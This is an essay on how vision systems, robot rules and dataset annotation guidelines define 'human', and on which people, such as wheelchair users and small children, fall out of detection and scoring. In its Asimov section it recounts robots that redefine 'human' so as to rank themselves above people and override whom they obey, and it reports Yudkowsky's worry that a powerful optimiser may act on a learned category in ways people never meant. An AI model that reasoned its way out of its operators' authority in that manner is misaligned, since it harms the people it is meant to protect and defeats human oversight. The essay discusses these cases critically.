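# How machines that see define "human" and "harm", and whom the definitions leave out

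## How a camera-based system decides that something is a person

Person detection is the part of computer vision that finds people in images. Driverless cars use it to brake for pedestrians, and mobile robots use it to keep clear of the people around them. The usual tool is a person detector, a program that marks each person it finds with a box and a score. The program learns what a person looks like from a training set, a large collection of images in which someone has already marked the people, rather than from a description written by engineers.

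Any rule that protects people from such a machine depends on this step. Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues (2024), in *AutoRT*, describe a fleet of office robots at Google DeepMind that worked under a written "constitution". One of its rules, adapted from Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, reads "A robot may not injure a human being." The language model that applied the rule never received the camera image. A vision-language model, which is a model trained on images and text together, turned the image into a short description and a list of five objects, and the language model proposed tasks from that text. If the text left out a person sitting in the corner, the rule had nothing to apply to. (Ahn and colleagues did not rely on the rule alone. Their robots paused when the force on a joint passed a limit, and a human supervisor kept them in sight unless barriers closed off the workspace.)

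Factory robots also have to distinguish people from objects. A robot maker interviewed in McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker* describes walking down an aisle towards a humanoid robot, which "needs to first recognize I'm a human, not a stone pillar" before it can power anything down. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Agility's newest humanoid drops to its knees when a human comes round the corner. It would presumably do the same for anything it classified as human, even a pillar, and stay standing if it failed to recognize a person.

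### From pixels to the brake

Most companies keep the details of their systems private, but *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes one system in full. SMIRK is an automatic emergency brake for pedestrians that runs only in a driving simulator, on a rural road in clear daylight with at most one pedestrian in view. These limits make it far simpler than the system in a real car, and easy to follow.

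The camera delivers ten images a second, each 752 by 480 pixels. SMIRK's detector belongs to a family of programs called YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), which divide the image into square cells. For each cell, the program proposes boxes that might contain an object, gives each box a confidence score, and predicts what kind of object it holds. Several boxes usually cover the same person, so the program compares them and drops the redundant ones.

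Then comes the threshold, the score below which the program discards a candidate. In SMIRK it is 0.448. A candidate that scores 0.45 stays and one that scores 0.44 disappears, and no later step receives any trace of it. (A higher cut-off gives fewer false alarms and more missed people.)

In SMIRK, a radar first detects an object ahead, and the software calculates the time to collision, assuming that the car and the object both keep their present speed and direction. The camera image goes to the detector only when that time falls below four seconds. For a car travelling at 15 metres per second towards someone standing still, this happens at 60 metres.

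If the detector classifies an object as a pedestrian, the system runs two checks. An anomaly detector compresses the image, reconstructs it, and measures the error. A large error means the image is unlike the training images. A set of simple rules then checks whether the detection is physically plausible, for example that the pedestrian is not in midair. If the combined confidence is high enough, the car brakes at full power.

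Borg and colleagues added the anomaly check to stop the car from braking for things that are not people. But the check can also reject a person the detector has already found. SMIRK applies the policy "once an anomaly, always an anomaly", so an object rejected in one frame stays rejected in every later one. The detector could miss someone whose body is rare in the training set, or the anomaly check could reject them.

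A single box has a position in the image but no speed. Camera-based systems therefore add a tracker, which links the boxes from successive frames into one path. The small passenger vehicle in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (2026) uses a YOLO detector to find the pedestrian, a tracker called ByteTrack to follow them, and a depth camera to get their position in metres. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes the pairing of detector and tracker as typical but limited, because a flat image contains no distances. Several of the projects it reviews convert the image into a bird's-eye view before calculating how close two road users came.

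Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, avoids that difficulty and lets a car brake without identifying what is in the way (class-agnostic detection). *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) describes software that groups laser points into objects, tracks them, and decides whether to request hard braking based on where they are and how soon the car would reach them.

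Working driverless cars combine these parts. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a fast module that fuses camera, lidar and radar data and produces "objects" with attributes. The objects include pedestrians, vehicles, fire hydrants and traffic cones, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Another component predicts what other road users will do and generates a path for the car, and a separate layer checks that path before the car follows it.

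The industry used to build separate modules for pedestrians, cars and traffic lights. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says that fewer, larger models work better. Stand-alone person detectors may therefore disappear from some cars, but the category "pedestrian" remains because the larger model still outputs it. Only a pure end-to-end system, which goes straight from pixels to steering, could do without the category. Waymo argues against that design because its decisions are hard to trace. There would be no bounding box to inspect, and a missed person would show up only in how the car drove.

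### Counting the mistakes

To test a detector, researchers need to know where the people are in a set of test images. Usually someone draws a box around every person; in SMIRK, the simulator supplies the boxes. The detector's boxes never fit these true boxes exactly, so researchers measure the fit with intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together.

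Suppose the true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, an area of 4,000. The detector draws a box of the same size, 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 30 × 100 = 3,000 pixels and together cover 4,000 + 4,000 − 3,000 = 5,000, so the IoU is 3,000 / 5,000, or 0.6. Most tests count a detection as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5. If the box were 20 pixels off, the IoU would be 2,000 / 6,000, or about 0.33, and the detection would fail.

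A box that passes is a true positive. A box that matches no person is a false positive, and so is a second box on a person whom the detector has already found, as *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (2023) explains. A person without a matching box is a false negative, in plain words a miss. True negatives hardly figure, because an image contains endless places where there is no person and no box. The miss rate follows from these counts:

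miss rate = false negatives / (true positives + false negatives)

Even with this simple formula, studies can count misses differently. Under the matching procedure in *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025), the box that was 20 pixels off counts as a false positive, and the person it failed to cover counts as a miss. Borg and colleagues record a miss only when the detector draws no box at all, so they would count one false positive and no miss in the same image. A miss rate also means little unless its cut-off is known, and Khoshkdahan and colleagues calculate miss rates at four cut-offs.

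A failed match does not always mean danger, either. Borg and colleagues show two boxes that count as false positives, one much smaller than the true box (IoU 0.3) and one much larger (IoU 0.4). If the person in either box had been on a collision course, braking would still have been correct.

Average precision, the usual headline figure for a detector, also takes false alarms into account. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are right, and recall is the share of people found (one minus the miss rate). *VATLD* (2020), a paper on traffic lights, gives an example that also works for people, with three true boxes and four detections, two of which match. Precision is 2/4, recall is 2/3 and the miss rate is 1/3. If the four detections, ranked from highest score to lowest, are right, wrong, right and wrong, then precision is 1 and recall is 1/3 after the first, and both are 2/3 after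 the third. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, here roughly 1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 2/3 = 0.56. The person the detector missed adds nothing to that area. Benchmarks often average this figure over several categories or several IoU cut-offs and report the result as mean average precision.

The miss rate is more useful than average precision for finding out whom a detector leaves out. Average precision combines misses with false alarms across all thresholds, while a car on the road runs at one threshold. Researchers can also sort misses by group because each involves a real person, but as Khoshkdahan and colleagues mention, a false alarm contains no person to classify as a child or adult, woman or man.

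The miss rate doesn't show, however, whether a detector misses everyone occasionally or the same people every time. A rate of 10% could mean that the detector loses everybody in one frame out of ten. At ten frames a second and 15 metres per second, the vehicle travels 1.5 metres during each lost frame, a gap that a tracker can often bridge. The same rate could also mean that the detector finds nine people in every frame and never finds the tenth, who is left without protection. Borg and colleagues partly guard against this second case by requiring that, in 99% of runs of five consecutive images, the detector miss a pedestrian within 80 metres in no more than one image.

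Some researchers count braking errors instead of scoring bounding boxes. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) does this in a simulator, recording when the car should have braked but did not, and when it braked hard unnecessarily. Borg and colleagues judged both kinds of error potentially fatal, but they considered a missed pedestrian highly controllable because the driver can still brake, which is not true of a car without a driver.

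### Joints and words

A box shows little more than where somebody is. Pose estimation also locates the body's joints, using the same fixed list of keypoints for every body. The street images that Khoshkdahan and colleagues worked with have 17 per person, including hips, knees, ankles, wrists and eyes. A program can calculate posture from these points. In their scheme, a knee bent by more than 12 degrees, or legs spread far enough at the hip, puts a pedestrian in a group that approximates walking, while straight, closed legs suggest standing.

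Vision-language models turn images and phrases into strings of numbers, called embeddings, and match a picture to a phrase when their embeddings are close together, rather than using a fixed list of categories. Ahn and colleagues used this to steer their robots. The robot's map stored an embedding and a position for each object, so the query "sponge" sent the robot to the object whose embedding was closest to that of the word. "Child" or "man on crutches" would work as a query in the same way, though the match may be poor. To steer the robots towards easy tasks, the team averaged the embeddings of a list of names borrowed from earlier projects, which includes "human" between "green soda can" and "jar of white candy".

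More recent systems that use robot constitutions give the model the camera image directly. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) uses the prompt for part of the task of recognising a person, warning the model that the robot's own arm may look human. The prompt explains that a human arm could belong to another person if a robot arm is also in view, but that a single arm is probably the robot's.

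These models do not replace the detector when a car has to brake. Waymo finds them too slow to control a moving car and, when used alone, too poor at spatial reasoning, so it uses them for hints about unusual scenes.

### Three ways to fail a person

The simplest failure is that the system does not detect the person at all. No candidate passes the threshold, so no track starts, and the planner treats the space as empty unless another sensor detects something there.

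The system may also detect the person but label them as something else. A miss rate alone does not distinguish this from the first failure, and a detector with a single category, such as SMIRK's, has no other label to assign. For detectors with several categories, researchers use a confusion matrix, a table with the true category in the rows and the detector's label in the columns. *PMMA* (Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau, 2026) includes one for each detector it tests. How much the error matters depends on the wrong label. If a cane user is labelled as a pedestrian without a cane, the planner still treats them as a person. If a person is labelled as a traffic cone, the car will probably avoid them, but its planner will assume that they will stay still. For a robot governed by written rules, the label can change whether a task is allowed. The constitution in *AutoRT* allows the robot to push plastic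 chairs, while the tasks that Ahn and colleagues devised as deliberately unsafe include pushing a chair with a person on it. If the scene description mentions the chair but omits the person, the dangerous task looks the same as the permitted one.

Finally, the system may detect a person correctly, which detection scores count as a true positive, but misjudge the body or its movement. Under the knee-angle rule above, someone sitting in a wheelchair and seen from the side would fall into the group that approximates walking. That rule only sorts photographs, but a car must make similar predictions about where people will be in a few seconds. If it predicts that a pedestrian will cross a seven-metre road at 1.4 metres per second, it will plan for a clear road after five seconds. Someone who walks at half that speed needs ten, and unless the tracker corrects the estimate in time, the car's planned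 path will run through a place where that person is still walking.

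## Defining "human" in words

SMIRK's detector learned what a pedestrian looks like from labelled images, without a definition. An engineer who wants a robot to obey a rule such as "do not injure a human being" might prefer to write one. The engineer could start with a dictionary entry for "human", which typically names the species, *Homo sapiens*, and a few of its traits, such as an upright walk, speech or a large brain. Philosophers have defined humans by bodily features, by species or descent, by a capacity such as reason, and by resemblance to a typical example.

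Any of these definitions works for a healthy adult. They give different results for an infant, who cannot yet walk or reason, and for a person born without arms. A corpse has a human body but is not alive, a mannequin has only a human shape, and a person in a chicken costume is human but does not look human.

| Definition | Infant | Person born without arms | Corpse | Mannequin | Person in a chicken costume |
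|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two legs, no feathers, broad nails | human | human | human | human, if only looks count | not human, if only looks count |
| Species or descent | human | human | human remains | not human | human |
| Capacity to reason | not yet | human | no longer | not human | human |
| Resemblance to a typical human | partial | partial | close | close | slight |

### Plato's chicken

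The definition in the first row is Plato's, and it is famous mainly because of a joke. In *Vitae philosophorum* (1925 edition), an ancient collection of philosophers' lives, Diogenes Laertius relates that Plato won applause for defining man as a featherless, two-footed animal. Plato's rival Diogenes of Sinope responded by carrying a plucked chicken into Plato's school and announcing, "Here is Plato's man." The definition then gained the clause "having broad nails". *A Joke in Diogenes Laertius* (2007) traces the original wording to Plato's dialogue *Statesman*, where the speakers arrive at it by dividing animals into smaller and smaller groups.

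Each feature added to a definition of "human" to exclude other animals can also exclude some people. Adding broad nails to Plato's "featherless biped" excludes a plucked chicken, but the definition still excludes someone born without legs, who is not a biped. It includes someone born without arms, because Plato never mentioned arms and toenails are broad too. An engineer describing the human body for a camera would probably mention arms, though, and requiring "two arms and two legs" would exclude that person.

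Plato's definition also contains the word "animal", which should exclude the mannequin, but a camera cannot detect whether a motionless figure is alive. A machine judging by appearance alone would count the mannequin as human and exclude the person in the feathered chicken costume.

People have also had trouble judging by shape who is human. In his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, the English philosopher John Locke repeated the story of a French abbot who looked so little like a human at birth that those present debated whether to baptise him. They baptised him and declared him a man provisionally, until time showed what he was.

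### Species, reason and resemblance

Defining a human by descent, as an organism with human parents, whatever its shape or abilities, would have settled the abbot's case at once. This definition gives the expected answer in all five cases, provided that "human" means a living human and the corpse counts as remains.

Defining humans by ancestry is much less useful to a machine, because ancestry does not show up in a photograph. A robot cannot run a DNA test on a figure that steps into its path, and a test would not be enough, since a severed finger has human DNA too. Adding "a whole, living organism" to the definition raises the question of when a human life begins and ends. In *The Laws Of Robotics*, a podcast conversation with the robot philosopher Sean Welsh, Bartneck (2021) brings up the unborn and patients in a coma as cases that people themselves find hard to judge. When asked whether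 a robot should assist in an abortion or in euthanasia, Welsh wanted people to decide in both cases.

The best-known definition by capacity is "rational animal", from the tradition that goes back to Aristotle. It handles the costume, the missing arms, the corpse and the mannequin, but it excludes infants and adults with severe cognitive disabilities. Its defenders can answer that these people are human because they belong to a kind of animal that normally comes to reason. But then membership again depends on species, and reason only describes the species.

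Defining humans by other capacities raises similar problems. In *Robots, Slaves, and the Paradox of the Human Condition*, Blum (2016) discusses a robot in an Isaac Asimov story and proposes that "to say 'I' is what makes a human being human". This definition would exclude infants, who cannot say it, and include any chatbot.

Perhaps no single feature defines "human". In his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein looked for something common to everything called a game, from chess to a child bouncing a ball off a wall, and found only overlapping similarities. He compared them to the likenesses within a family, where some members share a nose and others a way of walking. In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch found in experiments that people rated some members of a category as better examples than others (for birds, a robin over a penguin) and were quicker to confirm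 that the good examples belonged. She called the clearest examples prototypes.

Defining "human" by resemblance to typical people accommodates unusual bodies better than requiring particular features. A person without arms is less typical but still counts as human. The difficulty is that a mannequin in a shop window may look more like a typical adult than a newborn baby does. A machine that works by resemblance also needs a cut-off for how much resemblance is enough, like a detector's threshold, and what it treats as typical depends on the people it has seen before.

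Wittgenstein allowed that people can draw a sharp boundary around a loose concept when they have a purpose for it, as they do when writing a safety rule. A robot that stops for a mannequin usually loses a few seconds, while one that fails to stop for a person in a costume may kill them. The difference is smaller for a car in traffic, since braking hard for nothing has its own dangers. For a slow robot, it would make sense to define "human" too broadly and accept that it will sometimes stop for mannequins.

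### Human being, person and moral patient

A definition can also fail because it defines the wrong thing. "Human being" is a biological term. "Person" often means the same in ordinary speech, and a person detector marks human bodies without measuring mental abilities. Philosophers usually give the word a narrower meaning. Locke defined a person as a thinking, intelligent being that can consider itself as itself at different times and places. His definition excludes newborns but would include an intelligent alien. Lawyers use the word for anything that can hold rights and duties, including companies.

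A moral patient is a being whose interests count morally, so that others can wrong it. A moral agent is a being that can be held responsible for its actions. An infant is a moral patient but not yet a moral agent. Many philosophers also consider dogs moral patients but not moral agents. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can wrong the dead.

The wording of a rule therefore determines whom it protects before any camera is involved. A rule that protects human beings covers infants but not dogs. If it protected only persons in Locke's sense, it would exclude infants, even if the robot recognised them perfectly. A rule that protects moral patients would cover dogs, but its author would first have to decide which animals have interests that count.

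### Asimov's robots

Asimov's First Law of Robotics forbids a robot to injure a "human being" or, by doing nothing, to let one come to harm. The Second Law requires robots to obey humans and the Third requires them to protect themselves, unless doing so would break a higher law. According to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Laws of Robotics*, all three first appeared together in the 1942 story "Runaround", and many of the later plots depend on quibbles over what "human" means.

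*Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (Clarke, 1993) treats the stories as an engineering thought experiment to find out whether such laws could control real machines. As written, the laws put no class of humans above another, not even the robot's owner, though they don't recognise animals or other intelligent species. But a designer could describe a human in any number of slightly different ways, based for instance on skin colour, height or accent, and so change whom the First Law protects without changing its wording.

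In Asimov's novel *Robots and Empire* (1985), an overseer robot on the planet Solaria attacks a visitor called D.G., which the First Law should make impossible. According to the plot summary on Fandom, the robot's makers had altered its definition of "human" to include only those who spoke with a Solarian accent. D.G. realises that this also endangers the Solarians it was meant to protect, since any of them might slip into a different pronunciation.

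In a passage that Clarke quotes, the robots who discuss the problem in the novel conclude that narrow definitions can lead only to "measureless destruction", and they define human beings as all members of the species. This answers the Solarians reasonably well, but it does not explain how a robot recognises a member, which Asimov's robots sometimes cannot do. In one scene that Clarke cites, a robot built to look human confuses an ordinary robot enough to slow its reactions. In an earlier story, a robot runs for public office, and his opponent cannot prove from his behaviour that he is a robot, because a robot that obeys the laws acts much as a good man would.

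"That Thou Art Mindful of Him" (1974) instead widens the category until it includes the machines. A manufacturer wants to sell robots on Earth, where they will receive orders from children, criminals and fools as well as from experts. It builds a series of robots, all called George, that are supposed to learn whose orders deserve obedience. Two of them decide to judge people by mind, character and knowledge and to ignore outward form, such as skin colour or physical disability. Because this seemingly fair standard also disregards being made of metal, the Georges conclude that they are human beings themselves, and fitter ones than the rest.

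Their criterion defines "human" by capacity, which widens the category but also ranks its members, with the child and the poorly educated adult near the bottom. The question was originally about obedience, but "human being" appears in both the First Law and the Second, so redefining it to decide whom a robot must obey also changes whom a robot must protect.

Clarke also asks whether the idea of a human will blur into that of a robot as people acquire artificial limbs, pacemakers and dialysis machines. The answer depends on the definition. An artificial leg doesn't change a person's ancestry or ability to reason, but it matters if the definition is a list of bodily features. In "The Bicentennial Man", the story that Blum discusses, a robot named Andrew gradually replaces his mechanical body with an organic one. He decides that the remaining difference between him and humans is that their brain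 cells die, so he arranges to die too. He would still not be human under the species definition.

*The Naked Sun* describes a more practical gap. A character complains that roboticists have left the italicised words out of the First Law: a robot may do nothing that *to its knowledge* would injure a human being. With those words restored, a robot that fails to recognise someone as human can injure them without breaking the law. The rule given to the office robots described earlier had the same gap.

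Clarke tried to repair Asimov's laws by adding the rules that the stories take for granted, including one against building robots that are exempt from the laws. The set grew longer and lost the simplicity that had made it attractive, much as Plato's definition of a human did when his followers added broad nails to "featherless biped". Clarke suspected that any set of laws for robots would have some of the same weaknesses.

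### Yudkowsky's argument about categories

If written definitions keep needing repairs, a designer could instead give the machine examples and let it work out the category. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, argues in his August 2008 essay *Magical Categories* that this does not remove the problem. He was answering Bill Hibbard, who had proposed that machines learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and that engineers then make human happiness the goal of more powerful machines. Yudkowsky had objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces, and Hibbard had replied that a superintelligent machine would not mistake a tiny smiley for a human face.

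Yudkowsky begins his answer by distinguishing telling two pictures apart from putting them in a category. Telling them apart is easy because their pixels differ. But a picture is an example of "smile" or "human" only relative to a category, which people supply and which isn't in the pixels.

Yudkowsky then argues that a limited set of examples fits many categories equally well. Take an image of three pixels, each black or white. There are eight possible images, and 2 to the power of 8, or 256, ways of sorting them into members and non-members. If someone labels five of the eight, each of the other three could still be a member or a non-member, so eight different categories agree with every label. Yudkowsky's example is a black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side. The number of possible images alone has nearly 20,000 digits, and no training set could cover more than a tiny fraction of them.

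The category the machine learns depends on its inductive bias, a learning method's built-in tendency to prefer some rules over others. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a story that he never traced to an original source and says may not be true. In the story, army researchers trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. It did well on their own photographs, including those they had held back for testing, but no better than chance on the Pentagon's. All the researchers' tank pictures had been taken on cloudy days and all their pictures of empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to distinguish cloudy days from sunny ones. Similarly, photographs of standing adults fit both the category "human" and the category "upright figure with two arms".

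The last part of the argument concerns categories that depend on what people value, which Yudkowsky calls unnatural categories in a companion essay from the same month. He imagines one poison that destroys a kidney and another that destroys most of the brain but leaves the body breathing. People call only the second one fatal because they care more about the brain.

Yudkowsky's real-life case is Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose family fought in court over whether to withdraw the feeding tube that kept her alive. Suppose a machine learned "living" and "dead" from labelled photographs of ancient Greeks. Nobody in ancient Greece was on life support, so the people labelling the pictures would never have had to consider a case like hers, and the machine could not learn from their labels what they would have decided. Yudkowsky concludes that designers cannot fully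 convey such a category through either labelled examples or a written definition.

A commenter on MinibearRex's *Seq Rerun Unnatural Categories*, a later repost of the companion essay, doubted that natural categories can be told apart from unnatural ones. The commenter argued that if a natural category is one every rational being would have to use, there are none, and if it is one any such being could recognise, all categories are natural. This is a fair complaint about the label, but Yudkowsky's point still holds as a matter of degree, because a change in people's values moves the boundary of "fatal poison" but hardly affects that of "red".

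Everyone agrees that a person born without arms is human, so if a machine gets the label wrong, the fault lies in its examples or its inductive bias. More and better pictures could plausibly fix that, but they cannot settle moral borderline cases like Schiavo's. The people who would label the pictures disagree about whether the rule protects an embryo or a patient without a functioning cortex.

### What language models change

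Some who reread the essay in the 2020s thought that events had refuted it. Yudkowsky had mocked the idea of teaching a neural network chess by showing it winning and losing games, but strong chess programs now rely on networks trained on board positions. Language models also have no trouble with his central example. One that a critic consulted correctly distinguished microscopic smileys from what people want. On this view, it was a mistake to count all the categories that fit the data, because learning methods do not pick among them at random. Detectors support this point, since they could not reliably find pedestrians in new photographs if they chose categories at random.

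Text is also much richer than labelled photographs, because people use it to explain words, correct each other and argue about hard cases. A model can learn from it that a mannequin is not human, that a newborn is, and that a human need not have arms. It can even learn the arguments on both sides of the Schiavo case, which include the considerations that were absent from the pictures of ancient Greeks. This seems a good answer to Yudkowsky for the familiar cases.

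His defenders reply that he never doubted an advanced machine would *understand* what people mean; the difficulty was making it act on that understanding. They also point out that a category can be reliable on ordinary examples and still fail when a powerful system searches for whatever scores highest on it. That worry matters most for a machine that tries to produce as many instances of something as possible. It matters less for a robot that only has to avoid people, because the robot deals with the people it encounters and doesn't need to generate strange new examples.

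The way people use the word "human" is also an imperfect guide to its meaning. Blum begins his discussion of Asimov with slavery, whose defenders denied the humanity of people whom any definition based on descent would include. A model that learns the word from past usage learns from the writings of both slaveholders and abolitionists, so its designers still have to decide whose usage it should follow.

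Finally, a model can use a word correctly in text and still fail to apply it to what is in front of the camera, as the office robots' language model would if the scene description left someone out. A car's detector doesn't even have the information about people that a language model learns from text, unless engineers build it into the detector's training images and labels.

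## Defining "human" by labelled images

The makers of a training set have to tell their annotators whom to mark, and in doing so they define "person". The definition is an annotation rule, usually a few lines in a guide that hardly anyone outside the project reads.

Early rules for labelling people were short. Navneet Dalal and Bill Triggs, who released the INRIA person dataset in 2005, marked only upright people more than 100 pixels tall, so they left out anyone sitting on a bench. Annotators for the Caltech Pedestrian dataset, a collection of video from a car released a few years later, could choose between "person", "people" for a group too dense to separate, and "person?" for a figure they were unsure about.

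COCO, a 2014 collection of everyday photographs used to train many general-purpose detectors, has the most inclusive rule. "Person" is one of its 80 categories, and a baby, a surfer and a wheelchair user all receive that label. But wheelchairs have no category, so nobody can tell from the labels how many wheelchair users the photographs contain, or how often a detector misses them.

### The one-metre test

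Datasets for driving need finer distinctions, because a cyclist moves differently from someone on foot. Cordts, Omran and colleagues (2016), in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, wrote definitions for street scenes and used them to guide and check the labelling. To apply the label "person", the annotator imagines that the human moves one metre and stops again. The label applies only if the human would walk that metre. Toddlers, people sitting on chairs and people pushing a bicycle all count. Ten years later, *CorrMem* (2026) quotes this wording in full as the guideline for a system that outlines people pixel by pixel.

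In the Cityscapes dataset, anyone who would use a device to move one metre is a "rider". The devices listed include bicycles, horses, roller blades and wheelchairs. The *dataset overview* puts "rider" and "person" in a group called "human", so a wheelchair user belongs to the "human" group but does not get the "person" label.

Sorting people by how they move makes sense for a car, which has to predict where they will go, but it leaves out someone who crawls across the road, because they neither walk nor use a device. The outline of a person includes whatever they carry, such as a backpack, but not items that touch the ground, such as trolleys. Read literally, this rule excludes a walking frame or a cane from the outline of the person leaning on it.

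The distinction can also do damage when other teams borrow it. *InfraParis* (2023) defines "person" in nearly the same words and a rider as a human who uses a device to cover a distance, but its annotators drew detection boxes only for "person". A detector trained on those boxes has no examples of wheelchair users to learn from, even though the annotators outlined every wheelchair user as a rider.

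Other datasets define a person differently. In *SemanticKITTI* (2019), a set of laser scans, a person is a human "moving by their own legs, sitting, or any unusual pose", and anyone standing within arm's reach of a bicycle is a bicyclist. In Cityscapes, the same bystander would be a person. *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (2018) treats a wheelchair as a vehicle and its user as a rider, with a separate box for each.

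*CityPersons* (2017), which adds boxes to the Cityscapes images, sorts people by posture into four categories. These are pedestrians, who walk, run or stand; riders, who use bicycles or motorbikes; "sitting person"; and "other person", for unusual postures such as stretching. Annotators estimated the full body of pedestrians and riders, even when part of it was hidden. For the other two groups they boxed only what was visible, because bodies in those postures have no uniform alignment.

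Annotators don't always follow the labelling rules. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of driving datasets, reports that some annotations label people walking over a zebra crossing as a distant group. In the same data, reflections on car bodies and figures on posters also have that label.

### Wheelchair users in nuScenes

The nuScenes dataset, recorded in Boston and Singapore, has unusually detailed labels for people. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) describes 23 categories of object, including adult, child, police officer, construction worker, stroller, wheelchair and "personal mobility", which covers scooters and similar devices. Annotators drew one box round a wheelchair and the person in it.

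The nuScenes data card lists 208,240 boxes for adults, 2,066 for children and 503 for wheelchairs. There are fewer people than boxes, because annotators labelled each 20-second scene twice a second, so one person can account for about 40 boxes. The 503 wheelchair boxes could come from as few as 13 people.

Much of this detail disappears when researchers test a detector. According to the supplement to *nuScenes* (2020), the team merged similar categories and removed any with fewer than 10,000 annotations, which left ten. They put children in "pedestrian" with adults, and marked wheelchairs, strollers and personal mobility as "void". Police officers, with 727 boxes, are almost as rare as wheelchair users but also went into "pedestrian", so rarity alone can't explain the exclusion. The team evidently considered police officers, but not wheelchair users, similar enough to other pedestrians to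 be merged with them.

A void label does more than leave a gap. For a detector trained on the ten remaining classes, the place where the wheelchair user sits is background, so each such image trains it to mark nobody there. In testing, a detector that finds the wheelchair user and reports a pedestrian has no true box to match, which makes the correct answer a false positive. (The supplement mentions an exemption from scoring for bicycle racks, but none for wheelchairs.)

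The original labels remain in the files, so anyone can restore these people by changing the mapping. A companion set of camera images, nuImages, also has labels for children and wheelchairs, according to *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2023). But a label may have no examples. The driving dataset described in Fraunhofer IVI's *Annotation details* has a category "child" but currently contains no children.

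At the other extreme, annotators for Waymo Open labelled just four classes in the laser data: vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and signs (Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues, *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving*, 2019). The 2.8 million pedestrian boxes belong to about 23,000 tracked pedestrians, and the 67,000 cyclist boxes to only 620 cyclists. Waymo's *Perception* page lists the classes but doesn't mention wheelchair users. The details are in a separate specification.

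What annotators can see does not determine these choices. Under the standard rule at Scale AI, which annotated nuScenes, "pedestrian" includes sitting and standing adults, children and babies, but customers can choose to label children separately.

### Who counts in the score

A person can be correctly labelled and still be left out when researchers score a detector. Annotators can't be sure that a smudge 15 pixels high is a person, and it would be unfair to test a detector on their guesses. Dataset makers therefore mark "ignore regions", where neither a missed person nor an extra box counts as an error. In EuroCity Persons these regions contain people under 20 pixels tall, figures the annotators had doubts about, and groups they could not separate.

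Researchers who use the Caltech dataset usually report results for its "reasonable" subset, which contains pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall with no more than 35% of the body hidden. Because the height limit is set in pixels, shorter people must be closer to the camera to be included. In Caltech's images, a person's height in pixels is roughly 1,000 times their height in metres, divided by their distance in metres. An adult of 1.80 metres reaches 50 pixels at a distance of 36 metres, and a child of one metre at 20. A car travelling at 15 metres per second would cover those distances in 2.4 and 1.3 seconds. Missing every child of that height between 20 and 36 metres away does not affect a detector's score on this subset.

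The limit on hidden bodies has a similar effect. A wall 50 centimetres high hides 29% of an adult who is 1.75 metres tall, so the adult stays in the test, but it hides half of the one-metre child, who is excluded.

Laser-based datasets also have cut-offs. Caesar and colleagues had annotators label an object only if at least one laser or radar point fell on it. *LiDARFormer* (2023) explains that Waymo Open has two difficulty levels. The easier level contains objects with more than five laser points, and the harder level adds objects that have one to five points or that annotators marked as hard. The *nuScenes* supplement says that cars return more points because their surface is larger and more reflective. By the same reasoning, a child would return fewer points than an adult at the same distance, and so would fall into the harder level at a shorter distance.

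The rule for matching boxes also affects small bodies more than large ones. Seen from above, a pedestrian might occupy a square 70 centimetres wide. If the detector places its box 70 centimetres to one side, the intersection over union is zero. The same error along the length of a 4.5-metre car leaves 3.8 / 5.2, or 0.73. Caesar and colleagues found that average precision for pedestrians could not rise above zero with this measure, so they used the distance between the centres of the boxes instead and averaged the results over four limits. Under the loosest limit, a pedestrian can count as found when the detector places them almost 4 metres from their true position.

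| Dataset | Label for a wheelchair user | Left unmarked or out of the score |
|---|---|---|
| INRIA | none, unless upright | anyone not upright or under 100 pixels |
| Caltech | no separate label | in the usual test, under 50 pixels or more than 35% hidden |
| COCO | person | crowds marked as one region |
| Cityscapes | rider | groups that annotators could not separate |
| EuroCity Persons | rider, with a box for the wheelchair | under 20 pixels, doubtful figures |
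| nuScenes | wheelchair, then void | wheelchairs, strollers, scooters; anyone without a laser or radar point |
| Waymo Open | not given in the overview | anyone in an unlabelled zone, such as the far side of a highway |

### ImageNet's people

Engineers chose the categories in these driving datasets with a purpose in mind, but ImageNet, a collection of millions of labelled photographs that appeared in 2009, took its categories from a dictionary database called WordNet. WordNet, begun at Princeton in the 1980s, arranges English nouns in a tree from the general to the specific. The ImageNet team searched the web for pictures of each noun and paid crowd workers to confirm that the pictures matched the word. The tree had 2,832 categories under "person".

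Many of these words describe things a photograph cannot show, such as whether someone is an orphan or in debt. Others are insults. In their essay *Excavating AI* (2019), the researcher Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen listed categories such as "kleptomaniac", "loser" and "pervert", and described a picture of a child in sunglasses filed under "failure". Another category was "nonperson", which WordNet defines as a person regarded as nonexistent and having no rights.

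In *Towards Fairer Datasets* (2020), Yang, Qinami and colleagues, including two of ImageNet's original makers, judged 1,593 of the 2,832 categories offensive or sensitive and proposed removing them. They then had crowd workers rate how easily each remaining word brings an image to mind. Only 158 categories were both inoffensive and easy to picture.

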